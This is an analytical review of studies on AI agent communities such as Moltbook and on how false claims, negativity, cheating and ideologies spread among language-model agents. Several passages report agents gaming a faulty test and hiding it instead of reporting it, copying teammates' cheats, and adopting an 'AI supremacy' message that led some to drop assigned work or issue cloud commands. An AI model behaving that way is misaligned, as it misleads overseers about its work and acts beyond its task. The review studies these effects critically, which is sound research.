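Most agents did not stay long. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, found that tens of thousands were active for less than two weeks and only hundreds for three months or more. They compared the site with Reddit in the first half of 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. Reddit's activity grew over those six months, and its users replied to one another more than Moltbook's agents did.

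The security company Wiz, whose investigation De Marzo and colleagues cite, found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. It also found that the site had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. Only about 185,000 agents ever posted or commented.

Scripts produced much of the content. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merged ten public datasets running to the end of February and counted just over a million posts. About 57% were machine-readable commands for creating and trading a crypto token. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of these commands, 96% of that day's posts. Spam also distorted the comments. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with comments. These posts were less than 1% of their total but held about half of the comments the researchers had stored.

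It is less clear how much people steered the remaining activity. Goyal and colleagues cite Ning Li's finding that only a minority of the active agents were truly autonomous. According to Feng and colleagues, Li also used the timing of agents' activity to trace many of the site's viral episodes to people. De Marzo and colleagues think the volume of activity makes it implausible that people controlled individual interactions. That is a good argument against people typing the posts by hand, but one person could still tell 88 agents what to promote.

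### Negative posts and their replies

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) covers 2,894,804 posts and 1,479,965 comments from 27 January to 6 May. A program labelled each text negative, neutral or positive, and its labels matched human labels on 84% of 300 test items. Negative posts made up 8% of all posts and averaged 1.54 comments each, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones.

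The researchers then looked at the tone of the replies. As a check, they shuffled the replies at random to see what mix of tones to expect if tone did not carry over from one message to the next.

| Message replied to | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
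| Negative, with replies shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

Ben chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents attend to negativity and then neutralise it. The evidence that agents attend to it is stronger than the evidence that they neutralise it. Replies to negative messages are mostly neutral, but so are replies in general, and shuffling leaves the neutral share almost unchanged. Among the other replies, a negative message raises the negative share by about ten percentage points and lowers the positive share by about ten, so some negativity does carry over.

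Negative tone probably does not persist through many replies. If the tone of each reply depended only on the message it answers, the negative share would be 29.7% after one reply and 20.0% after two, and would settle at about 17.7%. This calculation is rough because 87% of the comments reply directly to posts, so the table contains little information about longer exchanges.

Feng and colleagues found a similar carry-over for open hostility between agents. On hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were also hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. But a topic that provokes quarrels could produce both the hostile post and the hostile comments.

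The finding that negative posts get 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones also calls for some caution, because the archive is missing comments. It contains about 0.5 per post, whereas Di Ciocco and colleagues collected about 5.5 per post over a period only three months longer. The ratio is unaffected if the same share of comments is missing from negative and neutral posts, but nobody has shown that it is.

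The token commands are another problem, since a program would presumably label them neutral and agents had little reason to answer them. If all of the roughly 600,000 commands from February are in the archive and received no comments, excluding them would raise the average for neutral posts to 0.58 comments and lower the ratio to about 2.7. But the commands can't easily explain why positive posts received so few comments, so negative posts probably do draw more replies.

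The share of posts without comments depends heavily on such details. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that 72% of posts from the first 60 days had no comments. The share was only 19% in data that ended on 8 February, the day before the token flood, and excluded mass-repeated posts.

The evidence from two smaller findings is mixed. In *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), the sentiment of posts and comments about science had almost no correlation with upvotes (0.03) or comments (−0.01). In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial posts, such as attempts to talk other agents into something harmful, got six times the engagement of normal posts over nine days of data. But engagement can include disagreement. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which posts that told agents to take some action were more likely to draw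 replies warning against it.

### Calmer language than Reddit's

Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with the Reddit communities of the same names, from 27 January to 9 February. The communities were consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and "offmychest", where people confess or vent. The sample had 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit.

Negative-emotion words were 64% rarer in Moltbook posts than in Reddit posts (1.0% of words versus 2.9%) and 55% rarer in comments. Anger words were more than 75% rarer, and positive-emotion words were 31% rarer in posts and 19% rarer in comments. Agents also said "I" much less often. These gaps remained when the researchers limited how much any one author could contribute.

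Agents used fewer hedges and fewer words that express certainty than Reddit users did. This resembles Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, which converged on moderate confidence. However, the Moltbook comparison covers what agents chose to write, not how they changed someone else's message.

Feng and colleagues also found less anger on Moltbook than on Reddit, but they found more joy and trust, which conflicts with Goyal and colleagues' count of positive words. Feng and colleagues had a language model judge each text as a whole, while Goyal and colleagues counted words from fixed lists. A polite, encouraging comment can read as positive without containing many of the listed words. The result on anger is more reliable because the two studies agree on it.

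Agents on Moltbook can write in calm language and still reply more to negative posts. Negative posts may draw attention because they are rare on the site, though nobody has tested this.

### Where the upvotes go

Commentary on Moltbook often mentions how unevenly votes are distributed among posts. The top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, according to a paper by Wang, Luo and Bai dated 31 January 2026, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The site was only a few days old at the end of January, so the figure describes its launch.

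*Form Without Function* (2026) reports a less extreme concentration of upvotes, with the top 1% of agents receiving 43.5% of them. It also measured inequality between posts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every post gets the same number of upvotes and 1 when a single post gets them all. The coefficient was about 0.78, which is still very unequal but below the minimum of 0.87 implied by the launch figure.

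Some accounts probably didn't get their karma through ordinary voting. In *Form Without Function*, the agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts. Mass voting by scripts is a likely explanation, since the site didn't check for automated registrations.

The content of a post explains little of its vote count. *Form Without Function* found that upvotes had a correlation of 0.063 with the number of words in a post, 0.018 with the presence of a link, and 0.317 with the number of comments. The correlation with comments is probably higher because the feed shows popular posts to more agents, who then comment and vote. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reports a stronger effect of length in 28,683 posts, where the shortest group averaged 3.0 upvotes and the longest 15.8. Even there, length explains only about 7% of the variation in upvotes, judging from the published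 averages and spreads. As with moral-emotional words on Twitter, length can noticeably raise the average but is a poor predictor of how any one post will do.

De Marzo and colleagues found one clear difference from human behaviour, in how upvotes grow with comments. On Reddit, the two grow roughly in proportion, so a post with ten times the comments gets about ten times the upvotes. On Moltbook, average upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a post with ten times the comments gets only about six times the upvotes. The researchers tested four explanations, including hidden downvotes, the author's standing and arguments in the comments, and ruled out all four. Because agents' replies and approval are separate, a study that measures one cannot stand in for the other.

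### Whether agents respond to votes

People often do more of what earns them likes. If agents do too, a feed that rewards engagement could change what they write as well as what they see. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to votes, while Li, Li and Zhou (*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, 2026) conclude that agents don't adapt at all.

Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what fraction of the agent's posts came after it. They treated a fraction above 50% as a sign that the upvotes had increased posting. The average was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and about 35% for agents with a karma of 5. They also measured how closely posts matched the agent's persona, with 1 meaning the same meaning. Among 9,214 agents, the average dropped from 0.345 before the most upvoted post to 0.256 after it.

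Neither test has a comparison group. If an agent's best post came at a random point among its $n$ posts, the expected fraction afterwards would be

$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

which is 25% for an agent with two posts and 45% for one with ten. The 35% for low-karma agents is therefore about what chance would produce for an agent with three or four posts.

The 60% for high-karma agents is above chance, but votes may not be the cause. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that half of all comments from the first 60 days had appeared by day 9, while half of all posts had appeared only by day 16. Early posts got more attention, so an agent's best post was probably an early one, with more posts to come.

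The finding about drift in content has a similar weakness. In the same dataset, agents' posts and comments moved away from their personas over the agents' first seven days, whether or not the agents had just had a popular post. The scale used to measure the drift is also doubtful, because texts paired with a random agent's persona had a median score of 0.49, higher than either average in the test.

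Li and colleagues compared each block of ten posts by an agent with its next ten. Within the first block they picked the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, and they measured whether the next block moved towards the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones:

$$NP = (d_{\text{next, low}} - d_{\text{now, low}}) - (d_{\text{next, high}} - d_{\text{now, high}})$$

Each $d$ is the distance in meaning between a block and the high- or low-scoring posts. If an agent's distance from its successful posts fell from 0.20 to 0.15, and its distance from its unsuccessful ones rose from 0.20 to 0.25, $NP$ would be 0.10. The actual values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Feng and colleagues' tests lack this check.

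The two results can both be correct, since they measure different things. An agent could post more after a success, or drift from its persona, without making its posts more like the one that succeeded. Li and colleagues' data also end earlier, on 8 February, and exclude posts repeated more than 1,000 times, while Feng and colleagues' data run to 28 February and include the token flood. The flood would add many posts after an agent's early success and take its content far from any persona. A person who saw an agent do well might also have told it to post more.

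Li and colleagues provide the better test of learning from votes, but it needs at least 20 posts per agent, which excludes most agents. It would also miss learning if scores mostly reflected visibility, because agents would then have nothing useful to learn from them. An experiment could settle whether agents learn from votes by giving extra votes to randomly chosen posts, then comparing what agents with and without the extra votes wrote next.

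The same researchers also tested whether agents' posts become more like the posts they comment on. After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts were no more similar to that post than its previous 20 had been. The result was much the same when the comparison used a random post from the same day instead. Commenting on a post therefore doesn't seem to lead agents to repeat its content in their own posts, at least during the site's first 12 days.

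### What replies and votes leave out

Replies and votes don't measure transmissibility. A reply answers a message without passing it on, and a vote helps a post reach more readers only through the feed's ranking. These studies also didn't count how many agents saw each post, so a post with many replies may have had a larger audience or a more responsive one.

Counting agents also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Agents with the same owner may have the same instructions, and many agents probably run on models from a few companies. If the behaviour of $n$ agents has an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as this number of independent agents:

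$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If 88 agents have the same owner and a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they provide about as much information as two independent agents. Studies of millions of comments calculate p-values without accounting for this correlation, so their results look more certain than they are.

Agents differ in writing style. Goyal and colleagues trained a program to identify the author of a text from 50 candidates, and it was right 90% of the time for Moltbook agents and 46% for Reddit users. But a persona can change how an agent writes without changing which posts its model tends to answer, so a recognisable style doesn't show that an agent judges posts independently.

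The largest gap in this research is accuracy. Ben chaabane, De Marzo, Di Ciocco, Feng, Goyal and Li, with their colleagues, measured tone, topics, votes and who replied to whom, but none of them rated whether posts were true. We therefore can't tell from their data whether false posts got more replies than true ones, or whether negative posts were less accurate than neutral ones.

The closest thing to an accuracy check is a small test by Li and colleagues, who published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen of these drew comments, and on five of those fifteen the comments named an account or a post. The names proved valid in only one case.

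## False claims and cheating in groups of AI agents

The large Moltbook studies did not rate posts for accuracy, so they can't show how agents treat false claims. Researchers can test this in laboratory experiments, where they write the claims themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, had one agent promote an invented claim to five others over ten rounds of discussion. They repeated this with 540 claims and ten language models. The models accepted 0 to 9% of the claims when asked about them directly, but the agents accepted 34 to 96% by the end of the discussions.

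These figures may not show that falsehood spreads easily among agents, because most of the effect came from planted articles that the agents found by searching, and the study had no true claims for comparison.

### Six agents and a simulated web

One of the invented claims is that Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in China in 2022. In an opening round, the promoter sends its neighbours a message supporting the claim and publishes an article about it on a simulated web. Every later round has four steps:

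1. Each agent searches the web, using the claim itself as the query, and sees the top three results.
2. It accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain, and explains why in a short message to its neighbours.
3. It rewrites a private memory of up to 300 words.
4. The promoter publishes another article, and so does every agent that accepted the claim.

The promoter's instructions tell it to believe the claim and never change its mind. The other five aren't told to favour either side or warned that anyone might be lying. The web starts with 1,618 background pages on related topics, none of which mentions the invented things.

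The table shows what share of the five agents, on average, accepted a claim in the final round when every agent could message all the others. In the last column, the promoter ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers used a balanced sample of 100 claims.

| Model of the five agents | Asked directly | Promoter on the same model | Promoter on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
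| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |

The Claude models and GPT-5.5 resisted better than the rest, especially when the promoter was the small model, Qwen3-8B. Opus's acceptance fell from 47% to 10% with that promoter, a drop too big to be chance. Opus may write more convincing articles than Qwen3-8B. Models might instead trust text that resembles their own, but Llama-3.1-8B is evidence against this, since its acceptance rose from 65% to 81% when Qwen3-8B replaced a Llama promoter.

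### One article was enough

To find out what persuaded the agents, Yu and colleagues removed their sources of information in turn. These tests used Qwen3-8B for every agent.

| What the agents could use | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (asked directly) | 4.1% |
| Memory | 6.6% |
| Conversation | 27.5% |
| Conversation and memory | 29.8% |
| Web search | 85.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

The discussion added nothing to what agents learned from searching. In another test, the model judged claims without other agents, using ten search results that included one planted article. It accepted 88% of the claims, and at least 98% when five or more of the ten results were planted articles.

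Agreement within the groups was nearly complete. All five agents accepted the claim in 81.7% of cases, and in the other cases an average of fewer than one of the five did. But groups that could only search, without messages or memory, were unanimous on 84.8% of claims. The five agents in these groups were copies of one model, and they had entered the same query and read the same three results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar uniformity in a project where agents built a game together. Of 30 agents that started at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

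Repetition could also lead a more careful model to accept a false claim. One invented claim was that Amazon runs a drone research division called Project Bindweed. In the first round, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 was uncertain because only one source named the division. In the second round, its search returned two articles naming the division, and the agent accepted the claim, citing "two independent sources". Agents in the experiment had written both articles, since no background page mentioned the division. The agent then published a third.

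The fourth step in each round, in which persuaded agents republish the claim, had little effect on acceptance, even though it could create a feedback loop. When the researchers stopped the five agents from publishing, acceptance was almost unchanged at 83.1%, because the promoter's own articles were enough to persuade them.

### Plausible and impossible claims

The researchers sorted the claims into four levels of plausibility. On average, four Qwen models accepted 97.8% of highly plausible claims, such as a pop group adding a member, and 82.4% of impossible ones. Acceptance varied more by subject, with the models accepting 98.1% of claims about commerce, where new products appear all the time, and 72.4% of those about mathematics.

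The agents accepted four in five impossible claims partly because of how the claims were worded. One published example says that a 2024 paper identified a largest prime number and claimed that none exists above it. There is no largest prime, but a bad paper could still say there is, so an agent might accept that the paper exists without accepting its mathematics. In the published transcript, a Gemini agent read the claim more strictly and rejected it, citing Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

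### After the promoter leaves

In another test, the promoter stopped posting at round five, but its articles stayed online. By round ten, acceptance had moved by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, in both models tested. Yu and colleagues conclude that a false claim can outlive its source. The test supports this, but the agents still searched for the same sentence every round and could still find the articles. It therefore doesn't show that agents keep believing a claim once the evidence for it is gone.

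The beliefs carried over into later answers. For 260 of the claims, the researchers later asked the agents to recommend three items of the relevant kind, such as wristbands. Between 13 and 76% of the answers included the invented item, depending on the model and whether it searched again.

They then tried four defences with Qwen3-8B, against a baseline of 84.4%:

| Defence | Acceptance |
|---|---|
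| A reminder to judge independently and assess sources | 79.7% |
| "Official source" labels on the background pages | 83.4% |
| One refuting article, added after round five | 57.1% |
| A fact-check notice sent to all five agents after round five | 27.8% |

The reminder resembles the accuracy prompts that make people slightly less willing to share false headlines, and its effect was also small. The labels had little chance of working because the official pages contained nothing that supported or contradicted the claim.

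The refuting article had to compete for one of three places in the search results. By the end of round five, the promoter could have published five articles and the other agents 25, so the refutation may have competed with 30 supporting articles. This is close to displacement, the third step in the claim that spread beats accuracy, although the researchers did not measure how often the refutation reached the top three. The notice avoided that competition because it went directly to every agent. But the researchers never sent a notice calling a true claim false, so agents may have been deferring to the platform rather than judging claims better.

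Models can also repeat false claims without clearly accepting them, so a count of accepted claims would leave out some of the spread. In *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), researchers fed AI-written text back to models as source material. The models' output then contained more complete false claims but endorsed them less explicitly, often attributing them to somebody else.

### Why the result isn't an advantage for falsehood

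Every claim in this study was false, so it can't show that false claims have an advantage over true ones. That would require a comparison with true claims that are equally unfamiliar to the models and supported by equally good articles. The researchers also dropped candidate claims that a small Qwen model accepted without evidence, which helps explain why the direct answers started so low.

An agent that has never heard of a product can only weigh how likely such an article would be if the product were real. If $p$ is the chance that the claim is true before the agent reads anything, $a$ the chance that a true claim has a supporting article, and $f$ the chance that a false one does, then

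$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{article}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a product has a 50% chance of existing ($p = 0.5$) and 90% of real products have an article ($a = 0.9$). If only 1% of invented products have one, finding an article raises the chance that the product exists to 99%. If invented products have articles as often as real ones, the chance stays at 50%. In the experiment, every invented product had an article on the web, and nothing contradicted those articles until the researchers added a correction. The agents behaved as if articles were rarely fabricated. That trust was misplaced in this setting, and it is dangerous wherever people are paid to plant articles, but it would probably have led the agents to accept true claims just as readily.

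### Misinformation without a liar

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested true information as well as false. They gave models questions on commonsense reasoning, moral judgement and general knowledge, along with a short passage. A relevant false passage cut a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while a relevant true one raised it. Irrelevant passages usually changed it by 6 points or less.

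The researchers also rewrote each false passage in eight styles, including clickbait, rumour, propaganda and conspiracy theory. No style changed the odds of a wrong answer by more than a third compared with a plain false statement. So the styles people associate with viral falsehoods did little to make false claims more convincing to a model. These results don't show whether a model would pass them on.

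Then three agents debated each question after one, two or all three had read the false passage. None was trying to deceive the others. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote among three copies that had seen the same passages but never talked. When one agent was misinformed, debating was never significantly better than voting, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. When two or three were misinformed, debating often did better, by up to 24 points.

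The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers more often, not because its answer was especially persuasive. It disagreed with 50 to 93% of its peers, compared with 7 to 39% for an agent without the passage. When an agent without the passage disagreed with a peer, it adopted the peer's answer no more often if the peer was the misinformed agent than if the peer also lacked the passage. In the terms used for posts on Twitter, the false answer had more exposure but no higher transmissibility. Adoption also varied with speaking order. In some settings other agents almost never adopted the false answer if its holder spoke first, and in others they adopted it more than half the time if the holder spoke last.

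On the commonsense questions, true information spread better than false information. One agent with a true passage produced 48 to 81% of the gain that three such agents did, while one with a false passage produced only 25 to 28% of the loss that three did. The gap was smaller on the knowledge questions, and one of the three models showed none. The other agents often knew the right answer already, which helped true information spread. This advantage was absent in the experiment with invented products.

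That may also be why a warning worked better for Becker and colleagues. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of lost accuracy when the agents voted, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. An agent that distrusts a passage about everyday physics can fall back on what it already knows, but it has no such knowledge of the Smart Band Rowan.

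### A lying witness and an unheard one

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares true and false testimony most directly. Five agents each saw part of a story in which characters move an object around, and together they had to work out where it ended up. When all five were honest, a majority of the four agents other than the key witness reached the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When the key witness lied, a majority of the four did so in 14.2%. They endorsed the witness's false testimony more readily than its true testimony in the honest runs.

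The lies were hard to disprove, though, because each placed the false location later than the true one, for example by adding a final move that never happened. An honest agent who had seen the last real move would usually have no way to rule out a later one. The group also lost the liar's true testimony, and the liar defended its false account through three rounds of discussion. About half of the failed runs ended without agreement rather than with agreement on the liar's answer.

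Newer models are better at noticing an unreliable source. Anthropic had a model make decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while its more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

Groups of agents can also reach the wrong answer when no agent lies. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts for the right one were split among individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups chose wrongly because agents did not mention the decisive facts or did not press them against the apparent consensus.

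How far information spreads may depend as much on who holds it as on whether it is true. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), both accurate evidence and fabrications reached more agents when they started from a central agent, much as posts from popular accounts tend to spread further on Twitter.

### Why agents copied a cheat

Agents can also copy behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in grading to get a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents had instructions not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. A cheating agent wrote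 code that returned the wrong answer to pass the faulty test.

Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of each teammate's previous code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some problems may lead every team member to cheat, whatever the file contains. An experiment that planted the cheats avoids this. With no accepted cheat in the file, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with one in the file 96% did. Two other models also cheated more after seeing one. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra, which cheated 17% of the time without an accepted cheat in the file, reached 58% with one. The 44% comes from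 a sentence in the instructions saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. Among single agents that had seen no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it.

The agents seem to have picked up two things from their teammates.

- **Permission.** Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code in the file was the same. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as their reason.
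- **A method.** Every honest program failed, and the cheat was a working example of one that passed. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. A working cheat with no author or label raised cheating among single agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

In the experiment with single agents, those who cheated wrote their own code, so they had copied the idea and not the text.

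The cheat could spread without any agent holding a false belief. The "accepted" label was accurate, since the checker had accepted the cheat, and an agent that copied it was right to expect a pass. Agents on Moltbook showed no sign of moving towards posts that had earned upvotes, but an upvote is a much weaker guide to how an agent's next post will do than an "accepted" label is to its next submission. The experiments show how a badly designed reward spreads a behaviour, which is a different problem from an inaccurate message prevailing over an accurate one.

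The copying also depended on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' code, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds after Vaid planted a single cheater. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions cheated.

Some of that rise can't be contagion. Each network had 191 agents that could choose what to do, and 11% of them is about 21. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 agents must have cheated in the first round without seeing anyone do it. Vaid reports that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the 2% includes the second problem, it understates how often agents on the first problem cheated on their own.

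A teammate's warning that the test was faulty helped if it came early. With a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, and 82% copied one labeled as accepted in the file. Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

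### Models that play people

In all of these experiments, the models acted as AI agents. Other researchers ask models to play human characters and treat the results as evidence about people. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4o, each playing one of 21 characters such as a young parent or an investigative journalist, rewrote news articles 30 times in a row. The copies playing journalists and medical experts kept the facts best, and those playing parents, religious leaders and partisans kept them worst.

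The study had no human participants for comparison. Its measure is also misleading, because a rewrite that leaves facts out scores the same as one that makes them up. The score is how many of ten factual questions a reader could no longer answer from the rewritten text, and an average of more than three counts as "propaganda". The library article that Gemini shortened from 195 words to about 50 would probably qualify.

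Researchers who compared such simulations with people have found consistent errors. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used three surveys with 1,571 American and South Korean respondents. They gave models each person's profile, including age, politics, trust in science and the people they talked to, then asked the models the same questions about whether a false claim was accurate and whether they would share it.

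| | People | Models playing those people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between believing a claim and sharing it | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Variation in answers that the profile explains | 4 to 23% | 58 to 87% |

The simulated people shared almost only what they believed. Pennycook and colleagues found that real people would consider sharing many more false headlines than they believed. A simulation that ties sharing so closely to belief would mostly miss this gap, and so would overstate how well correcting beliefs reduces sharing.

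The models also almost ignored whom a person talked to, even though this helped predict the real answers. That is a serious flaw in a tool for studying how claims pass between friends. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, found a related problem when they compared how 200 volunteers and 200 simulated ones reacted to social slights, such as not being invited to a party. People used the whole range of the scale, while the models' answers clustered near the middle. The opinions of simulated Reddit users also varied less than those of the real users they stood in for. A new prompting method based on a psychological model narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

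Persona studies may be better evidence about agents that have personas, as those on Moltbook do, than about people. If an owner tells an agent to write as a partisan, its summaries may well lose more facts than those of an agent told to write as a journalist, even though real partisans might behave differently.

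## AI messages selected for how well they spread

In the experiments on false claims and cheating, researchers planted a single message or behaviour and counted the agents that took it up. Selection also requires many variants, a score for each, and further rounds that start from the highest-scoring ones. If messages that spread better tend to be less accurate, repeated selection should make the surviving messages less accurate. Two teams have run such experiments. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, varied messages and kept the ones that spread best between agents. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on whichever of their messages a simulated audience preferred.

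### Six agents on a shared project

Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea a mind virus if agents that adopt it then spread it to other agents. They had a language model write messages for an idea, tested how well each one spread, and had the model revise the best over several generations. Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were harmless. The other two, global dominance by one country (China, Germany or the United States) and AI systems ruling over people, were harmful.

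In the first setting, six agents work on a software project. Five of them take coding tasks from a common list, write files and message one another. The sixth starts with the mind virus in its instructions and can only send messages. Each agent gets 30 turns. At the end, the five coding agents learn that their memory is about to disappear and get one last chance to save notes. A language model scores each agent's notes from 0 to 3 for the idea, and the researchers count only a 3 (clear advocacy) as adoption.

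Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted both harmless and harmful ideas, while Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted only the harmless ones. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 were also susceptible to AI supremacy, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not. Adoption was low when the sixth agent could reach only one other agent, because the message usually didn't spread beyond that agent. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy often stopped their coding work and wrote the ideology into shared files. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and an agent sent a command to the cloud service hosting the project in only one of 20 trials.

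The finding that harmful ideas spread less well is probably right, but each idea had its own scoring rules, so a 3 for whales may not mean the same degree of conviction as a 3 for AI supremacy. The finding also may not apply to harmless falsehoods, such as an invented wristband, because these models refuse some requests on the grounds of harm and would not have that reason to refuse.

### A chain of agents that forget

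The second setting is a chain of meetings between two agents. In each meeting, the agents get ten turns each and can message one another. The system then deletes the conversation, leaving only the files on each agent's computer. If the second agent's files would lead it to pass the message on, it meets new agents. Because each meeting exposes only one agent to the message, the chain measures transmissibility directly, which the Moltbook studies could not do.

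The researchers also tested four messages that ask for an action, ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread steadily in both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The first agent in a chain infected its partner in 61% of meetings. Among later agents, 88% had saved the message in their standing instructions, which they read at the start of every session, and these infected 55% of the agents they met. The other 12% had saved it in some other file and infected only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. The average is

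$$0.88 \times 0.55 + 0.12 \times 0.17 \approx 0.50$$

so an infected agent has to meet about two fresh agents for the message to hold its ground (a reproduction number of 1). In a real network it would have to meet more, since some of its contacts would already have the message.

### Messages that lose their idea and keep spreading

The ideologies were harder to keep intact. The researchers ran them through ten meetings in a row and let a chain continue as long as the agents' files would keep the message spreading, even if the original idea was gone. They then asked the infected agents questions designed to bring out the ideology and scored the answers from 0 to 2.

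Some messages kept their idea to the end, but in others the ideology score fell while the infection rate stayed about the same. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' hardware and operating system. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only a commitment to take the next agent seriously.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons. Agents merged the message with their default instructions, which tell them to be helpful, and they paraphrased it into something they found more acceptable. Paraphrasing also degraded messages in the retelling experiments, but there every message was passed on exactly once. Here about half the meetings did not pass the message on, so the messages that reached the tenth agent had been through repeated selection, though some had lost their original content.

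Selection for spread preserves whatever gets a message passed on, which may not include its claim. Suppose that at each step 20% of the agents that receive the full message drop its claim, and that agents pass on the version without the claim as readily as the full one. After ten steps, only $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of copies still contain the claim, but the message has reached as many agents as if nothing had been lost. A researcher who counted only shares would wrongly conclude that the claim had spread intact. A version that says very little can displace both true and false versions, in addition to the usual concern that false versions displace true ones.

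Most of what the messages lost in these chains was political positions, some of them harmful, so the loss was if anything a good outcome. It did not necessarily make the messages less accurate. The researchers did not attach checkable facts to the messages, so the experiment can't show whether true details disappear sooner than false ones.

The ideology lasted longer when the researchers bred a new set of messages for the chain and scored them on preserving it as well as on spreading. Some of these messages kept their ideology mostly intact over ten meetings, largely because agents copied them whole. Many others scored well on the short chains used for breeding but lost their ideology on longer ones.

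### Selection that nobody scores

Once a chain is running, variants that agents don't pass on die out. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether this selection alone improves messages by running the four action messages through 20 meetings and comparing the surviving variants with the originals. For two of the four, some variants infected agents more often than the original had. In the published examples, the message's presentation and justification changed, but the requested action stayed the same. For the other two messages, most survivors were identical to the original.

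This experiment comes closer to natural selection than any of the other agent experiments, but it is small. Each variant got 50 trials, so two infection rates near 50% would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The researchers also wiped every file except the standing instructions, which made the changes easier to trace but the setting less realistic.

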